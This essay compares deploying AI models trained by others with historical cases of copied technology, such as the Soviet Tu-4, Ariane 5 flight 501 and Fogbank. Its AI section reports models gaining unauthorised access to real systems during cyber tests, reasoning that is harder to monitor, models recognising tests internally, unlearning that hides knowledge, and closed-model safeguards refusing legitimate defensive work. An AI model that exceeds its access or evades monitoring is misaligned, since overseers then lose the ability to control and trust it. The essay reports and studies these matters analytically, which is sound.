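# Deploying AI models built elsewhere: what copied technologies show about the risks

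## Copied machines and AI models that others trained

A developer trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and a deployer puts one to use. A few large companies do both, but a bank with a customer-service chatbot, a ministry that uses AI to summarise case files or a start-up that sells a coding assistant will usually deploy a model that somebody else trained. Such a deployer knows the model from the outside, by trying it and reading what the developer chose to publish. What can go wrong when an organisation relies on a powerful system that it did not build and cannot fully explain?

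States have been in a partly similar position before. Soviet engineers copied the American B-29 bomber in the 1940s, and other governments later reproduced foreign centrifuges and train controls. The copiers had the machine but did not know many of the designers' reasons for building it that way. These cases are useful mainly because they are old enough that historians can often tell which copies worked and what the copiers misunderstood, whereas most organisations that run somebody else's AI model have done so for only a few years. The comparison is imperfect because a copier has to manufacture a bomber and learns a good deal by doing so, while anyone can duplicate a model exactly in the time it takes to move a file and learn nothing. It is unclear whether this leaves the deployer of a model better or worse off than the copier of a bomber.

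### What training leaves behind

A large language model is a long, fixed series of arithmetic operations that turns a stretch of text into a list of probabilities, one for each fragment of text (a token) that could come next. The weights are the numbers that the operations use as multipliers. Before training they are random, and so the output is noise. During training a computer runs a passage through the model and looks up the probability *p* that came out for the token that really followed. It then works out an error, or loss:

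L = −log *p*

If *p* was 0.5 the loss is about 0.7; if *p* was 0.01 it is about 4.6. Calculus supplies, for every weight *w*, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the computer moves each weight a small step (of size η) downhill:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet much of an assistant. So the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Most developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

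Some of this later training is meant to produce safeguards, or measures against harmful behaviour. For example, a model may learn to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Other safeguards are separate from the weights, such as filters on requests and replies, checks on who holds an account, and human review of suspicious use. The model's operator runs these, and the model file does not include them.

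A model's weights are harder to interpret than a machine's blueprint. A draughtsman draws each line of a blueprint for some purpose and labels the parts, so a good engineer can often work out the purpose from the drawing. Developers choose a model's training data, the overall arrangement of its operations and the way its answers are scored, but the procedure described above sets the individual weights. There are also a great many of them. The largest open models of 2026 have up to 2.78 trillion, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Each weight can affect many unrelated answers, and one habit of the model can depend on a vast number of weights. A deployer with the file can therefore read and change any number in it and still be unable to say why the model grants one request and declines another very like it. Researchers have made real progress in recovering parts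 of the internal structure of some models, but their results are still far less complete than a blueprint.

The developer cannot read the weights like a blueprint either, but it has things the deployer mostly lacks: the training data, the failed runs, the test results, and the memory of why the team did one thing and dropped another.

### Five ways to come by a model

How much of that material reaches a deployer depends on how the deployer got the model. In the simplest arrangement, the deployer's software sends text to the developer's computers through the developer's interface and gets an answer back, so the deployer never receives the weights. The developer can fix a fault overnight for every customer at once, but it can just as easily change or withdraw a model that a customer's business depends on.

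Some developers instead license their weights, so that a customer with confidential data can run the model on its own machines. The developer then relies on a contract, rather than on keeping the weights in-house, to prevent them from spreading. This sometimes fails. In early 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

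An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), someone who holds the weights can copy them, run them on their own hardware and keep them for ever, and the vendor can no longer control their use. Sharma locates the dependence in the holder's desire for the next release. Open releases can also carry licence restrictions. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the licence required large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Open releases seldom include the training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of the training data needed to meet the standard definition of open-source AI. However, a public consortium in Switzerland released weights, data and training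 code together.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another by using the other's outputs as training data. The distiller sends the original model many prompts, records the answers, and trains a second model to predict them, using the same loss as above. This doesn't require access to the original's weights. The second model learns only from the answers to those prompts, so it may behave quite differently from the original on kinds of requests they didn't include. Some distillation is legitimate. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama model on answers from its own R1 model and published the result. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 4.6 million downloads of that model by May 2026. Anyone who deploys it is using an American base model with Chinese further training, and would need to ask both companies about it. Other distillation goes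 against the original developer's wishes. According to a congressional report described in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).

The remaining case is theft. Stolen weights run just as well as legitimately obtained ones. The thief may also have taken internal documents or may have only the weights, but either way has no one to ask for help when the model behaves strangely.

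| Route | Weights | Training data | Documentation | Developer's continuing support | What the deployer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | No | No | User guides and published reports | Yes, while the contract lasts | Anything to inspect; control over changes and withdrawal |
| Licensed weights | Yes, within the contract | Rarely | Public reports plus whatever the parties agree | Yes, as the contract provides | Usually the data; freedom to use the model outside the terms |
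| Open weights | Yes, permanently | Usually not | Public reports only | None owed; later releases if the developer publishes them | The data, the record of failures, the developer's outer safeguards |
| Distilled imitation | Those of the imitation | The recorded outputs, not the original's data | Its maker's own notes; public reports on the original | None from the original's developer | The original's weights; assurance that the two behave alike beyond the sampled prompts |
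| Theft | Yes, if the thief took all of them | Only if stolen too | Whatever came with the file | None | Updates, and anyone to ask |

The routes are less distinct in practice than they appear in the table. Many deployers of open-weight models have a legal right to the weights but never download them. They rent the model from a hosting company and use it through an interface, which puts a third party between them and the developer.

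The division of safeguards mattered in practice in the summer of 2026, after American AI models broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. When the company tried to analyse the attackers' code with closed frontier models, their safeguards blocked the work, according to The AI Wire. The team instead ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is Chinese, an irony that Stan (2026) noted in the headline of *Hugging Face CEO*. Hugging Face benefited from having a model with no outside operator who could refuse the work, but an attacker with the same file has the same advantage. An organisation that wants a well-behaved assistant has to realise that the outer safeguards are missing and build them itself.

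### How common such deployment is

Companies seldom say whose model runs inside a product, so the public evidence comes mostly from Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads there over the past year, more than those of any other country. The American share was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. The Decoder published a count limited to downloads in a model's first year, in which China had 44.2% and the United States 27.9% for 2025.

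These percentages are weak evidence of how much each model is used. Lambert and Brand explain that any request for a model's file counts as a download, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds more downloads than a company that fetches it once and then serves millions of people. According to The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's figures, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads since the platform began, and those with more than a hundred billion account for 1%. The download shares therefore mostly reflect small models for search and tagging.

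Derivative models, which people make by modifying another model's weights, are better evidence of reliance because their makers have at least chosen to build on the original. Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 language models and found that Chinese models were the base of 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 69 of those 70 percentage points. The method depends on uploaders naming the parent model truthfully, and it excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and files that only repackage a model for home computers.

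Published counts of Qwen derivatives differ by about a factor of two. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, as Fortune (2026) reported, while Hugging Face's own report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave 151,448. Hugging Face had noted in the spring that its count nearly doubled if it included every model with a Qwen tag, which may explain most of the gap. By the end of November, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

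Price is a large part of open models' appeal. In one software-engineering test that 凤凰网 cites from the same report, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average of $3.99 each, and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Open models' share of actual use varies considerably by platform. 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that they handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for running web applications. Closed models presumably handled the rest, so most requests there would have gone through the model developer's interface. In the same account, the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, all came from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Tencent, which publish open weights. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh.

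Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, have used Chinese open-weight models, as Smalley reports from a congressional investigation. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, built the model options of its Tinker product entirely on open weights. The AI Wire adds that most American open releases with more than a hundred billion weights are built on a Chinese model. The South Korean government dropped Naver Cloud from its programme for home-grown AI models because the company had used components of Qwen, according to Moon (2026) in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*.

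Countries also depend on the United States for AI. Moon describes a study of 1,845 derivative models that Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% had a Chinese base, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a Korean one. The American share had been 79.5% three years earlier, so the main change in Korea was which foreign country people relied on. Southeast Asia's leading regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases, and African projects for "sovereign" AI rely heavily on American cloud computing and grants, Sharma writes. Malaysia announced a sovereign system in 2025 that turned out to be DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, and retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

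For its hardest work, a government laboratory in Seoul or Nairobi may have little choice but to rent a model from an American company, over an interface and on the company's terms. On a test of scientific tasks that 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models scored under 10%.

Deployers may also not know, or not say, what they depend on. According to 李 and 唐 (2026), in *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*, none of the 102 companies surveyed in the Korean study said that it was using Chinese AI services, yet 14 of 57 code repositories kept by individual Korean developers involved Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen whom 李 and 唐 interviewed, sees no contradiction, since company surveys record formal purchases and code shows what engineers use. That explanation is probably right, but it is not very reassuring,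 because a company with no purchasing record of a model is unlikely to have asked how it was developed.

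## Design rationale: the reasons behind a design and who holds them

A company that asks how its model came about is asking for a design rationale, meaning the reasons for a design's features, including the alternatives the designers rejected, the assumptions they made and the limits they knew of. Buyers usually don't get one. They get a specification of what the product is or must do, and a manual on how to use it. Suppose a warehouse's specification calls for floor beams 40 centimetres deep, and its manual sets a load limit of two tonnes. Beams of 30 centimetres would have carried two tonnes, but the engineer made them deeper because the first owner planned to install a printing press that would shake the building. A builder can copy the floor perfectly without knowing this. Not knowing it becomes a problem only when a later owner wants to save money on thinner beams or install a second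 press.

Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have not written down and often cannot, such as a carpenter's feel for whether a beam is sound. An apprentice has to handle a lot of timber to learn it, however much the carpenter explains. The engineer who kept no notes about the printing press, by contrast, could still write them in five minutes if somebody asked.

### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

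On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the failure to guidance software that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The guidance unit contains gyroscopes, accelerometers and a small computer that works out where the rocket is pointing. Before launch the unit has to align itself, by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. As a check on its precision, the alignment routine calculates a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program first held this quantity as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with an enormous range. It then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers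 *n* in the range

−2¹⁵ ≤ *n* ≤ 2¹⁵ − 1, or −32,768 to 32,767.

During the flight the horizontal bias grew too large for this range and the conversion failed. The program had no instructions for handling the failure, so the unit reported a fault, saved a record of the circumstances and shut down its processor, as its specification required after any error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles fully to one side to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, which tore it apart.

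Engineers can protect such a conversion by adding instructions that catch an oversized number, but these take up processor time, and the team had set a maximum workload of 80% for this computer. It therefore analysed every operation that might cause an error and found seven variables at risk. It protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because it reasoned that they either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4 the value could not reach the limit during the relevant part of the flight, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

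The alignment routine also had no use after lift-off, and it kept running for a reason specific to Ariane 4. If controllers halted an Ariane 4 countdown in the last few seconds, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more and they might miss a short launch window. The designers therefore let the routine run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change something that worked. Ariane 5 broke up because of this routine, which the team had left unprotected for a reason that no longer applied.

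Many people had once known the reason, because partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect. But the Board found no reference to the justification in the source code, and concluded that the amount of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements, and the unit's specification didn't list its operating restrictions. The Board recommended that engineers give justification documents the same attention as code, and that outside reviewers examine the substance of the arguments instead of confirming that the checks had been done.

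The forgotten reason was only part of the cause. The rationale was weak to begin with, since the designers had never fully analysed what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off. The shutdown rule also rested on a questionable assumption. Its designers had planned for random hardware faults, which disable one unit and leave the spare healthy, whereas a design error disables both. The Board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the problem, and nobody needed to know the history to run one. This is fairly encouraging for an organisation that relies on somebody else's design, because it can test the design under its own conditions even if it cannot recover the reasons behind it. The rationale would still have helped engineers choose the test, since anyone who read that the margin depended on the flight path would have known to try the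 new flight path first.

A requirement can outlive its reason. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, was refurbishing the B61 bomb to requirements from the 1960s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that one of these requirements concerned conditions the military no longer used. The military command responsible took two years to tell the NNSA this and another two to change the requirement. In the meantime the agency worked on a substitute material that the bomb turned out not to need, with a cost overrun of $11 million. The engineers did this work because they faithfully followed a specification that was complete but out of date.

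### Knowledge that does not fit in a document

The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the idea of tacit knowledge, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins looked for it in practice in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser after a Canadian defence laboratory had announced one. The design was in print, and the scientists were competent and mostly willing to help one another, but Collins found no laboratory that had succeeded from published articles alone. Every successful group had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Consulting a well-informed intermediary who had never built one did not help, and even personal contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

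The groups passed on skill like a carpenter's, but also knowledge that neither side recognised. Collins later gave the example of an electrical lead that had to be short for the laser to work. Some builders kept it short because they copied the layout of a working device. However cooperative they were, they could not have told an interviewer that the length mattered, because nobody knew it yet.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who stressed how much of the work depended on judgement. The computer programs that simulate an explosion contain approximations, and a designer needs experience to know when to trust them. Newcomers gained that experience by working with older designers and comparing predictions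 with the results of test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design and testing stopped for long enough, people might lose the ability to use the surviving documents. A later generation would then have to reinvent the bomb to some degree, and in that sense the world could uninvent it.

Events since then have not really tested this bold conclusion. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, but the laboratories kept their staff, bought much better computers and went on certifying weapons. One factory did, however, stop making one material.

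### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Little else about it is public. Arms Control Wonk (2008) quotes the head of the contractor that ran the factory as saying that the composition, use and process of one such material were all classified. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, outsiders suspect that Fogbank is an aerogel, a very light porous solid, partly because officials mentioned a solvent commonly used to make aerogels.

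When the NNSA began to refurbish the W76 warhead in 2000, it needed new Fogbank, which it had not made on a production scale for years. According to GAO, the agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. It had also dismantled the plant, apart from a pilot line for small test quantities. The agency recognised the danger and planned a new factory, trial runs on the pilot line and research into a substitute. It then dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. The Navy also preferred a material already proven in nuclear tests. In a report on an earlier warhead, the agency itself had warned against this kind of confidence.

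The factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with its final batches, and an emergency programme failed to solve them in time, so the first refurbished warhead was a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the idle assembly plant ready. GAO blamed management, saying the agency might have avoided the delay if it had followed its own plan, particularly by opening the factory on time.

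Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, gave a more surprising explanation in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in its weapons journal. The engineers had reconstructed the old process, but it still did not produce the right material. They eventually found that the new material lacked an impurity that Fogbank needed to form the correct structure. In the 1980s, the impurity had come from a chemical in the raw material that reacted during purification. Better modern cleaning methods removed that chemical. The original makers had set a maximum for it, as is usual for a contaminant, but no minimum. Once the engineers understood this, they added the chemical on purpose.

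Better record-keeping would have helped with much of the Fogbank trouble, but no record of reasons could have included the impurity, because the original workers never knew it mattered. Their procedure worked, and a correct explanation of why came only when it stopped working. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, written from the disarmament side, argues that the country did not need newly designed warheads, since the laboratories recovered the knowledge once they gave the job some priority. That seems right for Fogbank, but the engineers had help that a foreign copier would have lacked, including the pilot line, some records and old Fogbank for comparison.

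### What an AI developer's rationale contains

An AI developer also has reasons for what it does, even though it does not choose the individual weights. Its rationale would cover at least these things:

- The choice of data. The team decided what to include, filter out or repeat. If a model knows little about nerve agents, the developer can say whether somebody removed the relevant texts or whether this is an accident that further training might undo.
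- The design of the rewards, meaning how the team scored answers in reinforcement learning. A developer whose raters liked agreeable answers has grounds to suspect flattery, including in places where nobody has tested for it.
- Failed runs. These are the rejected alternatives: models that the team trained and abandoned, and its best guess at what went wrong.
- Observed misbehaviour, in tests and in use, with the circumstances in which it appeared.
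- The reason for each safeguard, including what it assumes about the others. A developer might train a model only lightly to refuse some request because a filter outside the model already blocks it.

The last item most closely resembles the Ariane conversions. Safeguards use computing time and make a model refuse more harmless requests, so a developer has to decide where it can leave one out. A decision that is sound for the developer's own service may be wrong for a deployer who runs the weights without the filter.

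In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment left the models able to reach the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in the reports that accompany its releases. The developer did not prevent the incidents even though it knew about these faults and knew that the usual safeguards were off. Like the Ariane partners, it had the relevant knowledge but was wrong about the conditions in which its system was running.

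Some of a developer's knowledge is presumably tacit as well. Experienced staff may sense that a training run is going wrong before they can say why, and a deployer would not learn that skill from any document.

### Do developers understand their models?

One objection is that the deployer of an AI model may not be missing very much, because even the developer cannot explain most of what the model does. An Ariane engineer, by contrast, could have explained the unprotected conversion if asked.

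The premise is largely true. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes a 2021 observation by Elhage and colleagues that people, including the models' makers, keep discovering unknown abilities in large models years after training. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal operations produce its answers, and two leading teams have since adopted less ambitious goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, eight members of Google DeepMind's team describe a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards methods that help with particular problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside models. The team now spends more of its time on work that could improve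 safety within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

One reason for the change is that an easier source of evidence, the reasoning many models write out before they answer, is getting worse. Developers read this reasoning to catch bad intentions. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

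Researchers are still studying how models work and have made some progress. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, that mean nothing to a human reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information. They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, they checked these findings with other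 methods.

Evidence about neurons, the small units inside a model that switch on for some inputs and not others, is also encouraging. Researchers used to think most neurons mixed too many functions to be interpreted. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that neurons are easier to interpret than that, and show that an auditor can find hidden behaviours in a fine-tuned model by comparing its neurons with those of the original. Other tools remain noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one method of reading concepts from a model's middle layers mainly by discarding the groups of activations that gave poor readings. Researchers have a growing number of partial explanations of how models work, but these still fall well short of a complete description.

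But the objection confuses knowing how a model's internal workings produce its behavior with knowing how the developer made the model and how it has failed. A developer may not know which weights produce flattery but still know that complaints about flattery began after a particular change to the rewards and stopped when it reversed the change. Similarly, the Fogbank workers of the 1980s could not have explained the chemistry, but their records and experience would have helped their successors a great deal.

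The deployer of an open-weight model is not far behind the developer in the first kind of knowledge, because both have the weights and can use the same tools. Shone and Dunlap worked with open-weight models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their code and trained versions of their tool for several popular models. In one of their tests, AI agents using the tool found what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. A deployer who rents a model through an interface can do none of this. Nearly every deployer is far behind in the second kind of knowledge, because no tool can recover the developer's abandoned runs or old complaints from the weights.

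Unlike the people who tried to remake Fogbank, a deployer who copies a model file gets every ingredient, including any that the developer never noticed, so an exact copy cannot fail for lack of an unknown impurity. Someone who tries to reproduce a model by training can still fail this way. Even the original developer could in principle clean its data more thoroughly the next time and remove something useful by mistake.

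Trial and error can make up for some of the missing history. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, measured the result on standard tests and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and also worked on larger models. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. A deployer with the weights and some computing power could plausibly do the same without learning why the developer trained the model as it did. But the agents had a test for each fault, and somebody had to notice the fault before anyone could write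 the test. A developer's record of misbehaviour is therefore most valuable as a guide to what the deployer should test for.

The deployer should not accept the rest of the rationale without checking it, even if the developer provides it in good faith. Developers sometimes use a procedure called unlearning to try to make a model forget dangerous material. Shone and Dunlap examined public models in which unlearning had targeted cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide it instead of removing it. A developer that used one of these methods might sincerely record that the model no longer knows how to attack a computer, and might have left out another safeguard for that reason.

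## What copiers had to learn: bombers, bombs and missiles compared with model weights

Copying forces people to understand a thing only where they can't make an identical copy, because there somebody has to decide which differences matter. How much they learn therefore depends a good deal on how far the copy departs from the original. Someone can photocopy a page of Georgian without learning any of the language, but a typesetter who resets the page must at least learn to tell the letters apart, and an editor who shortens it by a third must be able to read it.

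Soviet engineers in the 1940s could not copy the B-29's sheet metal exactly, let alone its electronics, and they learned a great deal from building their version. Someone who deploys an open-weight model can copy its weights exactly without learning much about how it was built.

### The Tu-4

The United States ignored Soviet requests for the B-29, its most advanced bomber. But in 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war with Japan, so it kept the aircraft and interned the crews, whom it later let escape through Iran. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev, whose own heavy bomber was behind schedule, to copy the B-29 within two years.

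Tupolev's team dismantled one of the three intact aircraft, grounded another as a reference, and flew the third to gather data and train crews, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). It also took parts from the wreck. The engineers measured, weighed and photographed every piece of the dismantled bomber and analysed its material. They recorded about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 detailed drawings, with the work spread over 900 factories and research institutes, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*.

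American mills rolled aluminium sheet to fractions of an inch and Soviet mills rolled it to millimetres. The Soviet mills could not change over, so the engineers had to work out how strong each aluminium part needed to be and then choose a slightly thicker or slightly thinner sheet. Suppose a panel was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.59 mm, and the nearest metric sheets were 1.5 mm and 1.8 mm. The panel's weight and the pull it can withstand are both proportional to its thickness *t*. But a thin panel under compression usually fails by buckling, and the load per unit of width at which it buckles is

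N = K · E · t³ / b²

where *E* is the stiffness of the metal, *b* is the width of the panel and *K* is a constant that depends on how the frame holds the edges. With the thinner sheet the panel is 6% lighter but buckles at a load 16% lower. With the thicker sheet it is 13% heavier and buckles at a load 46% higher.

The engineers had to choose a thickness for each panel, because thicker sheet everywhere would have greatly reduced the bomber's range and thinner sheet everywhere would have made it unsafe. They could not do this just by measuring the original, because they had to know whether the panel would be pulled or squeezed, and how hard. In some places the team lowered the official Soviet strength margins to avoid further redesign. The finished aircraft came within 1% of its target weight, which suggests that they mostly judged correctly.

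Stalin had forbidden deviations from the original, and engineers needed a general's permission even to use Soviet parachutes. The ban made engineering sense, since a change to one part forces changes to its neighbours, and hundreds of factories making improvements at once would soon have produced parts that didn't fit. Suppliers lobbied for their own products, some of them better than the American ones, but Tupolev usually refused for the same reason. He also had a personal reason to refuse. The secret police had arrested him in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to Germany, and their chief, Lavrenti Beria, who was now enforcing Stalin's orders, might have taken a harmless improvement for treason.

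A ban on changes suits a copier who doesn't know the reasons behind a design, because a feature that works in the original is worth keeping even if nobody knows what it is for. But the ban works only as far as the new conditions match the old ones. The Tu-4 was meant to do the B-29's job in much the same way. The Ariane 5 team kept an alignment routine from Ariane 4 on a similar principle, but the new rocket flew differently.

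The Tu-4 first flew on 19 May 1947, and Soviet factories built about 850. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the project with modernizing the whole Soviet aircraft industry, from design bureaus to small suppliers, because so many of them had to make materials, instruments and switches they had never made before. The copiers mainly learned about manufacturing. They presumably had much less need to learn why Boeing had chosen a particular wing or cabin layout.

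Both the B-29 and the Tu-4 suffered engine fires, but these are poor evidence of a copied flaw, because the engine was one of the few major parts that Tupolev did not copy. The B-29 had the Wright R-3350. The Tu-4 had the Shvetsov ASh-73, which Soviet designers had developed from an earlier, smaller Wright engine after years of building Wright products under licence. CBS News mentions the American fires in connection with flaws that Soviet engineers copied, and quotes Vladimir Rigmant, the director of the Tupolev Museum, as saying, "Our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones." The Soviet fires may have come from the engines' common ancestry, from the copied installation around the engine, or simply from the difficulty of cooling a very large air-cooled engine. Soviet engineers eventually solved the overheating, and having developed the engine themselves must have helped.

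The popular story that Soviet workers copied a patched bullet hole is doubtful. In some versions, the hole is instead one that a Boeing worker drilled by mistake, and a team calculating the strength of every panel would probably have asked what the hole was for.

### A stolen bomb design and a captured missile

Soviet physicists had more reason than Tupolev to distrust what they were copying, because they had only a description of the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave the description to Soviet intelligence in 1945. The design surrounds a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeeze it from all sides at once, and slight unevenness can ruin the result. In *The Khariton Version* (1993), Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and Yuri Smirnov acknowledged that the bomb the Soviet Union exploded in August 1949 followed this design.

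The stolen description could have been wrong, or planted by American intelligence. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) recounts how the Soviet scientists rechecked the design with their own calculations and experiments. Most of them did not know it was stolen, so they were not tempted to take it on trust. Before they tested the copy, they already understood the bomb well enough to have designed a better one, lighter and about twice as powerful, which they tested successfully in 1951. They used the American design first because they knew it had worked and feared having to explain a failure to Beria. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence.

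Soviet engineers copied the K-13 missile from the American Sidewinder, a new type of heat-seeking missile that Taiwanese pilots fired at Chinese fighters in September 1958. According to the usual account, one lodged in a Chinese aircraft without exploding, and China eventually handed it over to the Soviet Union. The engineers found it far simpler than their own missiles. For instance, it needed no electronics to stop itself from rolling. A small notched wheel at the tip of each tail fin spins in the passing air and acts as a gyroscope. When the missile starts to roll, the wheels push hinged tabs into the airflow, and the tabs resist the roll. Gennady Sokolovsky, one of the Soviet engineers, later compared the Sidewinder to a university course in missile construction.

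An engineer who knows some physics can examine one of the wheels on a Sidewinder missile's fins and work out what it does. Copiers learned a lot from the Sidewinder because they could infer much of the reasoning behind its design from its parts. A deployer who opens a file of model weights finds no parts whose purpose can be worked out this way.

### Has copying become harder?

These copies date from the 1940s and 1950s. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have since become much harder to copy because they are more complex, even with the help of globalization and computer espionage. Political scientists had generally assumed that a rising power could save money and time by copying its rivals. Gilli and Gilli think this was roughly true before the First World War but no longer is.

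They give two reasons why copying has become harder. First, the copier now needs what they call absorptive capacity, meaning laboratories, test facilities, skilled staff and experience of earlier projects. These have become so specialised that a good car industry is no longer much help. Three screws protruding a few millimetres can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. In the 1980s the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Second, more of the knowledge is tacit and spread over thousands of people, so no defector or stolen blueprint can supply more than a fraction of it.

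One of the two imitators in their historical test is Germany. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906 and made every older battleship obsolete, Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had neglected turbines and long-range gunnery. Germany still caught up within three to five years, and in some respects it went ahead. The steelmaker Krupp, for example, could produce six-inch armour about as good as British eight-inch plate.

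China had far more help in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter. According to the Gillis, its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth aircraft designs. China also obtained the wreck of an older stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it hired engineers who had worked for Western firms. Its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began, but it was easier to detect from the sides and rear than the F-22 and had weaker engines. China spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. One of the new engines exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later the engineers had reportedly still not found the main cause.

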